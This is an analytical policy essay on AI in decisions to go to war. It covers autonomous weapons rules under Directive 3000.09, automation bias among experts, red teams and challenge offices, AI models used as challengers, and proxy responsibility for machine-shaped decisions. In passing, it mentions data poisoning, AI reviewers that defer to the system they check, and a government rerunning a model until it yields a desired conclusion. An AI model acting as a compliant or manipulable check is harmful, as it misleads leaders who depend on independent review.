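A return to human control after the first exchange would give both governments a chance to stop. This safeguard would have to work without communication under water, so a vehicle that loses contact should cease fire and leave. The people who take over may still escalate. In a fictional war scenario published by the European Leadership Network, a drone swarm attacks an American carrier group, and the Pentagon responds by authorising a bomber to strike a naval base on Hainan that houses Chinese nuclear-armed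 submarines.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on such systems is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. These account for much of what goes wrong in the first two scenarios.

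The directive is still in force but may soon be replaced. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement was public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense when the current version came out. A fully autonomous fleet like State A's would need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review for urgent military need.

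| Safeguard | What it could have prevented | Does the 2023 directive require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on place and time | An indefinite patrol near foreign warships | Yes, but commanders choose the limits |
| Limits on targets | The attacks on the cruise ship and the shore | Only in general terms, through the laws of war and rules of engagement |
| Ceiling on the response | The move from jamming to missiles | No general ceiling |
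| Return to human control | The sinking of the second warship | Only when a weapon can't keep within its limits; it must then stop or ask an operator |
| Testing against hostile systems | The fight between the two fleets | Yes, against adversaries that adapt |
| Testing against allied systems | Accidents between friendly fleets | Not explicitly |
| Protection of data and software | The poisoning | Yes for cybersecurity and tampering; the defence act for 2026 separately orders a framework that covers data poisoning |

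Two exemptions in the directive matter for automated self-defence. The senior review does not cover certain operator-supervised defences that target objects rather than people, including those protecting bases, crewed ships and uncrewed vehicles on operations. If B were American and an operator supervised its vehicles, their rule of firing back might therefore be exempt from the senior review, though not from the testing requirements. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it places no limits on an automatic cyber counter-attack.

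Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, nine months after the 2023 version took effect, the Pentagon was saying little about which weapons had gone through it.

The directive is meant for weapons, not for decisions to start a war. An official summary, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), says that people who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the law of war, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. Testers would check whether State A's fleet does what its commanders intend, but nobody would have to check whether the president has the authority to permit what they intend. The rewrite could add that check, for instance by requiring the president's written approval for any system that may fire first at another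 state's forces in peacetime.

Congress has also concentrated on weapons. The Senate committee's draft for 2027, which is not law, includes manual controls that would help in all three scenarios if the vehicles could receive a signal. The compromise bill from the House contains a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, a fairly narrow defensive use.

Rules elsewhere have similar limits. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but in practice reviewers look mostly at how it would perform in a war already under way. Britain's 2024 directive sets no conditions for an automatic first shot. The most concrete binding limit on time is in the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after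 the person who laid it loses control of it. No treaty sets a comparable limit for an armed underwater vehicle.

### Do safeguards make a state too slow?

Every check takes time, and an adversary may exploit the delay. Osoba, a LinkedIn researcher who proposes a minimum standard for governing military AI, describes a hypothetical case in which review slows a defender's decision and so weakens deterrence.

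In a hypothetical case, a defender has 100 missile launchers, and an enemy attack would reach them ten minutes after launch. Without a review, the defender detects the attack, assesses it and fires back within four minutes. An eight-minute review delays the response to minute twelve, by which time the attack has destroyed 80 launchers. An adversary who expects retaliation from 20 launchers instead of 100 may decide that the attack is worth the risk, in which case a review meant to prevent war has made it more likely.

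A state could choose in advance which actions need no review. The defender could launch interceptors and move its launchers automatically in the first minute, while people would still decide whether to strike back. If this cuts its losses from 80 launchers to 30, the defender has 70 left at minute twelve, and most of them will still be there an hour later. A false alarm would use up some interceptors and a lot of fuel, though moving the launchers carries the same risk of alarming the adversary as Zala's proposal for nuclear warnings.

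The same division works for cyber attacks. A network can disconnect infected machines in seconds without damaging anything abroad, and counter-attacking an hour later is rarely much worse than doing it at once. Waiting also lets investigators check who was responsible, which is often unclear at first.

A state can also gain time by making its forces harder to destroy. Shelters, spare runways, decoys, scattered launchers and submarines let it absorb a first strike and respond later. Deterrence then depends on the adversary's belief that a response will come, and the speed of that response matters much less. These measures are expensive, and geography can make them inadequate. A small country with one main port and a dozen launchers may have nothing left after ten minutes. Surviving a first strike also helps little against an enemy who wants to seize a border town and then dare the defender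 to retake it, although seizing the town usually takes hours, which is long enough for a review.

Automatic retaliation is dangerous for the small country, even if it may look like the only option. If a false alarm triggered it, a state that can't survive a first strike would be starting a war with a stronger neighbour. The risk of a mistaken launch also gives the neighbour a reason to destroy the missiles early, because deterrence works only if an adversary expects to be safe when it holds back. The small country would probably do better to automate interception and seek help from allies, but if it has neither interceptors nor allies, Osoba's difficulty remains.

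Much of the current pressure for speed concerns a different delay, the time before weapons are deployed. Testing a fleet for another six months before deployment does not slow its response at sea. Yet the Pentagon is trying hardest to cut this delay. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November memorandum from Secretary Hegseth aims to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. The department also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operating stage by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

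Buying defences faster makes military sense, because drones change quickly and a defence that arrives two years late may be useless. But officials may use the need for fast reactions in combat to justify skipping tests in peacetime. A week after the president ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A shorter test may be a reasonable risk for a small interceptor that only hits drones, but it would be a poor one for a fleet that can sink another country's warships.

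## Who checks the machine's advice, and what makes the check real?

When AI only gives advice, people usually have more time than a crew under missile attack, so someone can check the advice before anyone acts on it. How useful the check is depends heavily on who does it. A reviewer may know too little about the subject to spot a mistake, or be too junior to object to one. Governments have already tried to solve both problems, mostly after intelligence failures that had nothing to do with AI.

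### Experts in the loop

Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, argues that subject specialists should weigh an AI system's output on whether to go to war. She calls this "experts in the loop". In her brief for the policy report compiled by Erskine, she rejects full automation, in which the machine would make and carry out the decision, and "technicians in the loop", in which the people involved would be skilled mainly in the technology. She considers both inadequate because AI increases the volume of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects, and people need knowledge of the subject to interpret the information and judge what might follow.

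Suppose a model predicts that a neighbouring army is about to attack, based on the army's moving field hospitals to the border. A technician can confirm that the satellite feed works and that the model is running as designed. A specialist on that army may know that it moves the hospitals every September for an exercise, and would ask whether it has also cancelled leave. The technician might catch a fault the specialist would miss, such as an image with the wrong date, so a government needs both. Davis's argument is about who should decide what the prediction means.

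She proposes that states prohibit automating decisions to use force, make senior experts core decision makers, teach them the basics of AI and keep testing their knowledge of their own field. No government has publicly adopted this arrangement. Her examples of experts are high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists. That is too narrow for a decision on war, which also needs diplomats to judge whether talks could still succeed and lawyers to judge whether force would be lawful.

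Some evidence suggests that expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four experiments with no sign of the bias, all of which tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the experiments that did show the bias used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. But those workers also had little reason to care about the answer, so motivation may explain part of the difference.

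Experts who do care can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists, and much further, from 80 to 20 per cent, among inexperienced ones.

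Experts on foreign governments may be less reliable than radiologists, because they seldom learn whether they were right. A biopsy can settle what a shadow on a mammogram was, but when an expected invasion doesn't happen, the warning may have been false or the adversary may have changed its mind. In a long study of political forecasts published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. That is a reason to score experts' forecasts as well as the machine's, but not to hand the question to technicians, who would know even less about it.

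Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* objects more broadly to relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes at the last moment. It argues that in fast-moving situations people have the same limited information as the system, are less able to process it, and are under stress. This argument is persuasive for a missile warning but much less so for a war that a cabinet has debated for three weeks, because an expert then has time to telephone an embassy or ask for another satellite pass. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that human checks often fail for reasons outside the person's control.

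### Does training help?

Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo, another contributor to the Australian National University project, thinks analysts and leaders need different kinds of AI training. Analysts should learn how to measure a model's performance and work with the particular system early enough to know its record. Leaders need to know that a model can miss cases that were rare in its training data and that an impressive dataset may give no indication of an enemy's intentions. Erskine thinks they should learn that the outputs are data-driven guesses.

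Two of the measures on Heng's list for analysts, recall and precision, show why this matters. Recall is the share of real attacks that a system detects, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet weeks. If an attack happens once in a thousand weeks, then over that period the system will give, on average, about ten false alarms and 0.9 correct warnings, so only about one warning in twelve will be correct. A minister who has heard that the system "catches nine attacks out of ten" could easily take a warning to mean a 90 per cent chance of war.

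Some training already exists. Stanford University runs an AI boot camp for congressional staff, and a Pentagon education strategy from 2020 divides personnel into six groups, from those who lead AI work to those who only use its products. Britain's defence laboratory has commissioned stories about future threats from science-fiction writers. In one, over-eager commanders break the rules of war while experimenting with AI. Heng suggests adapting role-playing games such as *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as American and Chinese leaders, to decisions on the use of force. None of this training is compulsory for a president or prime minister, and leaders are short of time. In a survey that Heng cites, 58 per cent of executives had never taken any AI training.

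Evidence on whether training works is mixed. The West Point cadets who took the aircraft test followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians, but their training may not have been the cause. The clearest warning comes from a medical study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

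The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment. That average covers all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, the loss in the flawed cases was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not make the doctors safe from bad advice.

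Training can also make people too sure of themselves. Heng warns that trained analysts may become overconfident or complacent, and Horowitz and Kahn's survey had already pointed to the danger of knowing only a little about AI. Access to an AI tool may have a similar effect. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40 per cent when it was wrong. They reported more confidence with the AI switched on, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

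In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these descriptions gave no information about its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding only to a claim of testing. That is sensible if the claim is true, but it leaves them exposed to a vendor who exaggerates.

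How people use the advice may matter more than what they know about AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. An analyst could write down an estimate first and then explain any change. This takes little effort but doesn't fully solve the problem, because participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments also answered first, and many still switched. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. An organisation that requires a two-page memorandum to reject a forecast, but only one click to accept it, is therefore encouraging analysts to accept it.

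Practice with a system that fails would probably also help. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Airport security services deal with this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' monitors. An intelligence agency could similarly plant false forecasts in its exercises and record who notices them.

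### What makes officers trust AI?

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, a group that will produce many of America's future generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The officers read nine short scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war against an equally powerful enemy, and rated their trust in the technology from one to five. *Trust but Verify*, his earlier account of the survey, published by the Modern War Institute, reports nearly a hundred usable responses, which produced more than 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the armed forces.

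The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which each scenario combined features at random so that Lushenko could estimate the effect of each one separately. He varied nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians killed, the soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other country used the technology. He then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

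| Feature | Comparison | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Highest instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
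| Platform | Ground or space instead of air | No clear effect |
| Other users | Rivals, allies or partners | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, equal to about one and a quarter steps on the original five-point scale. Saving more soldiers raised trust, but less strongly. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but average trust was almost the same under American rules (0.66) as under international ones (0.67), so the officers may simply have wanted some regulation. They trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person. They were not hostile to AI, and most of their conditions for trusting it were reasonable.

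The results are less informative about the decision to start a war than the article's title suggests. In the scenario, the war has already begun and the technology belongs to an army fighting it. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level, from the battlefield to strategy, but he did not test this. He also told the officers how many civilians the system would kill, whereas a cabinet deciding on war would have only a forecast, perhaps from the same AI.

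Trust is not the same as good judgement. Lushenko defines it as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform reliably, and he acknowledges that this may amount to over-reliance. No scenario had a right answer, so the survey can't show whether officers who trusted AI more would have made better decisions. He recommends bringing policy into line with servicemembers' attitudes to build more trust, but more trust would be useful only if the systems were reliable. When he extended the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. This is not encouraging, because they were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission.

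### Team B and the Office of Net Assessment

Even a well-trained analyst may hesitate to contradict a forecast that all their colleagues believe. Some governments have therefore created a challenge function, which is a person, office or procedure with a duty to question the assumptions and advice behind a decision. The best-known kind is the red team, a group that argues the adversary's side or attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. The RAND Corporation pioneered red teams in the 1960s in simulations of war with the Soviet Union.

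In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outsiders see the agency's secret material on Soviet forces and write competing assessments. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the most famous panel, known as Team B. It concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions, and the agency then made its estimate more pessimistic. Heng counts this as a case of outsiders correcting an intelligence agency. But an agency can also change its mind under political pressure, and its agreement doesn't prove the challengers right.

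Many of Team B's claims about weapons turned out to be wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it had built by then. It found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s and found that it had consistently overestimated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. So the original estimates were probably already too high when Team B pushed them higher. The panel's defenders reply that its real subject was Soviet intentions, and Warsaw Pact plans that came to light after the Cold War did include early use of nuclear weapons in Europe. Even so, the organisers had picked members known for a darker view of Moscow than the CIA's, so it was easy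 to predict which way they would disagree.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had a better claim to success. The Nixon administration created it in 1973 to compare the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals, and questioning assumptions was part of its job. It argued that the CIA was understating how much of the Soviet economy went to defence, and in 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimate. Hudson Institute's *Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust*, by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, credits the office with contrarian work that repeatedly changed American strategy. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to the version of the article published by CNAS (2025).

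On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo reassigned all its employees and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2025), the Pentagon promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities. What happened next is unclear. Some later accounts describe the office as restored with a smaller budget, but in June 2026 the Pentagon's historians, the OSD Historical Office (2026), listed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The list records posts and may be out of date, or the new office may have less standing than the old one.

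RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) argues that closing the office increased the risk of miscalculation and escalation with China. That is plausible, though the office usually looked twenty or thirty years ahead and would not have checked a warning of attack as it arrived. It would have helped with a decision on war mainly by telling leaders beforehand how their forces really compared with an adversary's. The office's critics included Senator Chuck Grassley, who had long questioned whether its spending on outside contractors served its purpose (Lubin, 2025).

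The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to find faults in AI systems before commanders relied on them, has also shrunk, though it still exists in law. An August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites a finding by congressional auditors that his reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Australia has kept at least a small version of net assessment, whose director in the defence department attended the Australian National University project's policy roundtable in 2024.

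### Britain after Iraq

Britain's defence ministry published *The Good Operation* in 2018 in response to Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry. The handbook tells staff that anyone may challenge a proposal in the interest of a good decision, and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". It recommends red teams, war games and outside opinions to prevent groupthink. All of this could apply to an AI forecast. A junior analyst who doubted one could cite the handbook, but it is only guidance for the ministry's own staff.

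In 2022 the ministry went further and created the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge. The office commissions outside work, runs red-team exercises and war games, and has worked with the Foreign Office to write a training pack on challenge. Defence Intelligence can supply information to rebut the office's reports. Heng proposes using such existing bodies to question AI recommendations, which would be quicker than creating new ones. There is no public evidence that the office has questioned AI recommendations for a decision on the use of force.

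Another British initiative, Cosmic Bazaar, is a forecasting tournament in which 1,300 civil servants have answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. Such a tournament produces a record of who tends to be right. If a model entered the same tournament, a minister could compare its record with those of the people questioning its advice, instead of trusting either on reputation.

### The Office of Special Plans

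Before the Iraq war, the Pentagon also had people whose declared purpose was to question the CIA. The Office of Special Plans worked under Douglas Feith, the department's head of policy, who defended its work by saying "It's healthy to criticize the CIA's intelligence". That is hard to dispute as a general principle, but Senator Carl Levin accused Feith's staff of manipulating intelligence to support a policy the administration had already chosen.

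The most damaging evidence concerns a small group in Feith's organisation, which people often confuse with the Office of Special Plans. The group argued that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a close relationship, which the intelligence agencies doubted. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Feith's organisation had acted inappropriately, though not illegally, by circulating alternative intelligence assessments that did not make clear how far they departed from the agencies' consensus. Its staff left out a slide criticising the CIA's methods when they briefed the agency's director in August 2002, but included it when they briefed officials at the White House a month later.

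The CIA therefore had no chance to answer the criticism before it reached people close to the president. Team B, despite its errors, had at least argued its case with the CIA's analysts. A government that wanted to misuse AI could repeat the Iraq episode with little effort by running a second model on selected reports until it produced the desired link, then presenting the result as an independent check.

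Both episodes also pushed assessments towards a larger threat. A challenger who asks only whether analysts have missed a danger can make war more likely. To support restraint, someone also has to ask whether the danger is smaller than it looks and whether there is another way to meet it.

### When is a second opinion independent?

Suppose a reviewer misses 30 per cent of the errors in AI assessments. A second reviewer who is equally good and works independently will miss 30 per cent of the errors that got past the first, so 9 per cent will escape both. If the second reviewer instead copies the first one's verdict half the time, the pair will miss 30 per cent of errors in that half and 9 per cent in the other half, or 19.5 per cent overall. The second reviewer then catches only half as many of the first one's missed errors as an independent reviewer would.

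Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones, each reviewer misses 30 per cent overall. If all errors were equally hard, 9 per cent would get past both reviewers, but here 13 per cent do. A third reviewer of the same kind would help little with the hard errors, but someone with a different source of information might catch them.

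An agency can reduce copying by having the second reviewer write an opinion before reading the first reviewer's. It should also make sure the two don't rely on the same chatbot.

### Where the challenger sits

An office far from the leader is easy to ignore, but one that works too closely with the people it criticises may come to share their assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to put the challenger outside the unit that produced the assessment, with a right to send objections to the leader and a duty to show them to that unit first. The right prevents a department head from keeping an objection from the leader, and the duty prevents what happened with Iraq. Allies can act as challengers too. A partner that distrusts the AI behind a warning may hesitate to join a war. Heng thinks that hesitation offers some protection, although it also makes joint action harder when the warning is true.

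Access is of little use if the objection arrives after the leader has announced a decision. In a 2024 report, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed short expert briefings just before high-stakes national security meetings that rely on AI-enriched intelligence. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ had commissioned the report. In ten minutes, an expert could tell ministers which judgements came from a model, how the model had performed before and what would change its answer. That would partly replace the labelling rule that the United States dropped in 2026.

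The institute proposed making the briefings optional, however, and the leaders who most need one may be the most likely to decline. A briefing just before the meeting also leaves no time to investigate a doubt. A better rule would give ministers the briefing by default and send the experts the AI-based assessment a day earlier whenever the crisis allows. Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen would go further and deliberately leave spare time in the process. He suggests using virtual-reality exercises to find the speed at which decision makers can no longer reason about what they are doing.

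Challengers also need protection from reprisal. In August 2025 Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after a leaked preliminary assessment from the agency cast doubt on the president's claim that American strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. The Pentagon did not give the assessment as the reason, but an analyst deciding whether to dispute a forecast that the White House likes might still connect the two. A fixed term of office, or a rule that only the legislature can abolish the post, would make a challenger harder to remove but would not make a leader listen. After the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's cabinet secretary told Parliament that the spirit of challenge inside meetings mattered more than which meetings took place.

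### Can another AI do the challenging?

An AI assigned to challenge an assessment could read every report behind it and produce objections within minutes, at any hour. The research arm of the American intelligence agencies has a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on analysts' draft reports, pointing out overlooked evidence and weak arguments. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute have suggested that an analyst's AI might usefully be "a bit feisty or argumentative". But people tend to defer more to a machine that seems human, so an argumentative one could talk an analyst out of a correct judgement.

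The best evidence in favour again comes from doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the advice contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a coloured traffic light showing how accurate three AI models from different families had rated it. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

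The same benefit would be harder to get in a decision on war. The medical cases had known answers, and the other models had presumably learned enough medicine to recognise many of the planted errors. But no model has learned what a foreign leader will decide next week. Sarah Logan of the Australian National University points out in the report compiled by Erskine that developers train language models largely on online text, most of it in English. Three models from three companies could therefore lack the same information about an adversary's internal debates and all approve the same mistake.

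A model that reviews another system's work may defer to it, as a person might. *Trusting the Tool* investigates this in software security, where language models check programs for flaws with the help of a conventional scanning tool. It tests whether it helps to have the model commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. An intelligence agency could use the same procedure by giving a second model the raw reports and withholding the first model's forecast until the second has made its own.

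An independent team should choose the second model, which challenges the assessment, and write its instructions. If the office that wrote the assessment does this, it can ask for mild criticism or rerun the review until the objections disappear. A person on the independent team should take any serious objection to the leader. Officials can't threaten an AI model's career, but they can switch it off without anyone resigning in protest.

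## Who answers for a decision that a machine shaped?

Reviewers and challengers can miss a bad forecast, and a government may then go to war because of it. Suppose a state attacks a neighbour to prevent an invasion, and it later emerges that nobody was planning one. The prime minister trusted the head of intelligence, who trusted an analyst, who trusted a machine-learning model that had passed its tests. The company that built the model had met its contract. The officials and the company can all truthfully claim to have followed the procedure.

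Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when no one person can fairly be blamed for an outcome that a machine helped to produce. Sienknecht (2024) applies the idea to decisions on war and argues that it is ethically unacceptable for a state to use lethal violence when nobody can be blamed for any wrongdoing.

### Where the gap comes from

The model cannot take the blame, because it is not a moral agent. A moral agent can understand reasons, weigh them and act on them, so it is reasonable to hold it to duties and condemn it when it fails to meet them. Most adults qualify, and many scholars think that states and other organisations do too. Erskine and Miller hold that language models only imitate these abilities. Some people would dispute this for the models of 2026, but retraining or deleting a model would still not give the victims of a mistaken war anyone to hold to account.

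People who rely on an opaque AI model can cite its opacity as an excuse when it is wrong. On a common view, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they contributed to it, could have known what might follow and were free to act differently. An analyst who could not have discovered the model's error does not meet the knowledge condition. But this excuse is weaker than it looks, because the analyst knew the model was hard to check and relied on it anyway.

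The "problem of many hands", which is much older than AI, arises when so many people in a large organisation contribute to a decision that no single contribution seems to explain it. AI adds more contributors, including developers and the workers, often in another country, who label training data. Some contributions are easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering the results. Software that ranks intelligence reports could similarly push a cabinet towards war without recommending anything.

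### Proxy responsibility

Sienknecht, a researcher at the European University Viadrina in Germany, proposes that people take responsibility for what the machine did. She calls this proxy responsibility, where one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of a machine or another actor that cannot bear it. Similarly, a dog's owner answers for its bite because nobody blames a dog the way they would blame a person.

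Sienknecht looks for these proxies in the political, military and economic structures around the AI, and argues that the web of proxy responsibility must become denser as machines become more autonomous. For a tool that summarises reports, naming the analyst who checks the summaries might be enough. An automated cyber defence would need more people, perhaps the minister who authorised it, the head of testing, the supplier and an officer with the power to switch it off.

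A government can't make someone a proxy just by naming them. Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, argues that an AI oversight body would create the preconditions for assigning proxy responsibility to individuals. The ordinary requirements for blame suggest these preconditions are that the proxy knows enough about the system to judge it, has some power over how the government uses it, and accepted the job before anything went wrong.

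The power need not include watching every output. Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control an autonomous system by limiting in advance where and how it operates. He writes about weapons, but his argument also applies to automated self-defence. An official who let an underwater fleet fire at anything that seemed about to attack could answer for the ships it sank, even if the official was asleep when it fired.

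Sienknecht describes the oversight body in her brief for Erskine's policy report. Its members would be experts in law, ethics and technology, representatives of civil society, developers, decision makers, and the integrators who fit AI systems into organisations. It would be part of the military, alongside other departments rather than above them, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems. It would advise people in all of these on decisions to use force, give ethical guidance and provide democratic oversight. She does not propose giving it a veto. She would separately ban fully autonomous weapons.

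This membership would bring together knowledge that governments usually keep separate. A developer may know that a model performs badly on naval data, while a lawyer knows that the case for self-defence depends on a naval forecast. But the developers would be helping to review their own product, and the decision makers would be advising themselves. The body would be more credible if both groups gave evidence to it and left the conclusions to the other members.

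Its place in the military is also awkward. It would be close to the people who use the systems but would probably depend on the armed forces for its budget and staff. Like any other challenger, it would need a right to address the cabinet directly.

### Can people volunteer for the blame?

Proxy responsibility assumes that someone can accept responsibility for something they did not do. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener (2022) asks whether declaring that one accepts responsibility is enough, as saying yes can be enough to give consent. He discusses a proposal by the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens that a military commander can and must accept in advance liability to blame and punishment for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command cause.

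Kiener rejects this, but he thinks people can make themselves morally answerable for what an AI system does, before or after it causes harm. Being answerable roughly means owing others an explanation and a response to their complaints, which is different from deserving punishment.

Proxy responsibility is more plausible if it means a duty to answer for a failure rather than guilt for it. Suppose a general signs a statement accepting all blame for a forecasting system, and the system fails because of a fault that the supplier concealed. Punishing the general would satisfy a demand for a culprit, but it would be unfair and might let the supplier escape punishment. The legislature could still reasonably expect the general to appear before it, explain why the armed forces trusted the system and say what will change. A government could impose that duty, but not guilt, by appointing the general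 to the role.

Governments may choose proxies because they are expendable. A colonel with no say over whether the cabinet uses a model would be convenient to dismiss after a disaster. A proxy who answers for a model's use should therefore have authority that matches the responsibility, including at least the power to delay that use.

### What an advisory body could answer for

Someone who only gives advice can still deserve blame for it. If the oversight body assured ministers that a model had passed tests on recent mobilisations when nobody had run them, its members would have failed at their own job. That failure would not make them responsible for the war, since ministers could have rejected the advice and may have had other reasons to fight.

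The body could also recreate the problem of many hands among its own members. If twelve people approve a system by seven votes to five, each member of the majority can shift responsibility to the other six. To prevent this, a named member should sign each part of the assessment, such as the test results or the legal analysis, and the body should record dissents. This would also fit Sienknecht's aim of assigning responsibility to individuals.

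The more serious danger is that the ethics board would protect the leader. A president whose war turned out to rest on a false forecast could say that the country's best experts had approved the system. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter on military AI, warns that confidence scores and procedural validation can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that violence is technically authorised and not their own act. An ethics board's approval could easily have the same effect.

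Advice can have this effect without any AI, as it did in Britain in 2003. The Chilcot inquiry found that before the invasion of Iraq, the cabinet received the attorney general's conclusion that war would be lawful, but no written account of the arguments against it. The conclusion made it easier for ministers not to examine the question. It did not protect Tony Blair's reputation, since much of the public still blames him for the war. An oversight body could reduce the danger by never declaring a system "approved" for decisions on war. It could instead list what the model is bad at, and the leader could sign a statement of why the government relied on it anyway.

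Time is a further difficulty. If a warning arrives at two in the morning and the cabinet has to decide by six, a committee of ethicists, engineers and civil-society representatives will probably not have met, and some members may not have clearance to read the warning. Osoba's point about slow reviews weakening deterrence also applies here. The committee would have to do most of its work before the crisis, by examining each system, stating which uses it is fit for and writing a page on its known weaknesses. A duty officer could bring that page to the meeting, though even this may be too slow when a leader has only minutes to decide. The members would answer for their earlier judgement of the system, but nobody could reasonably expect them to answer for a decision that ministers took overnight.

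### Did responsibility ever leave the leaders?

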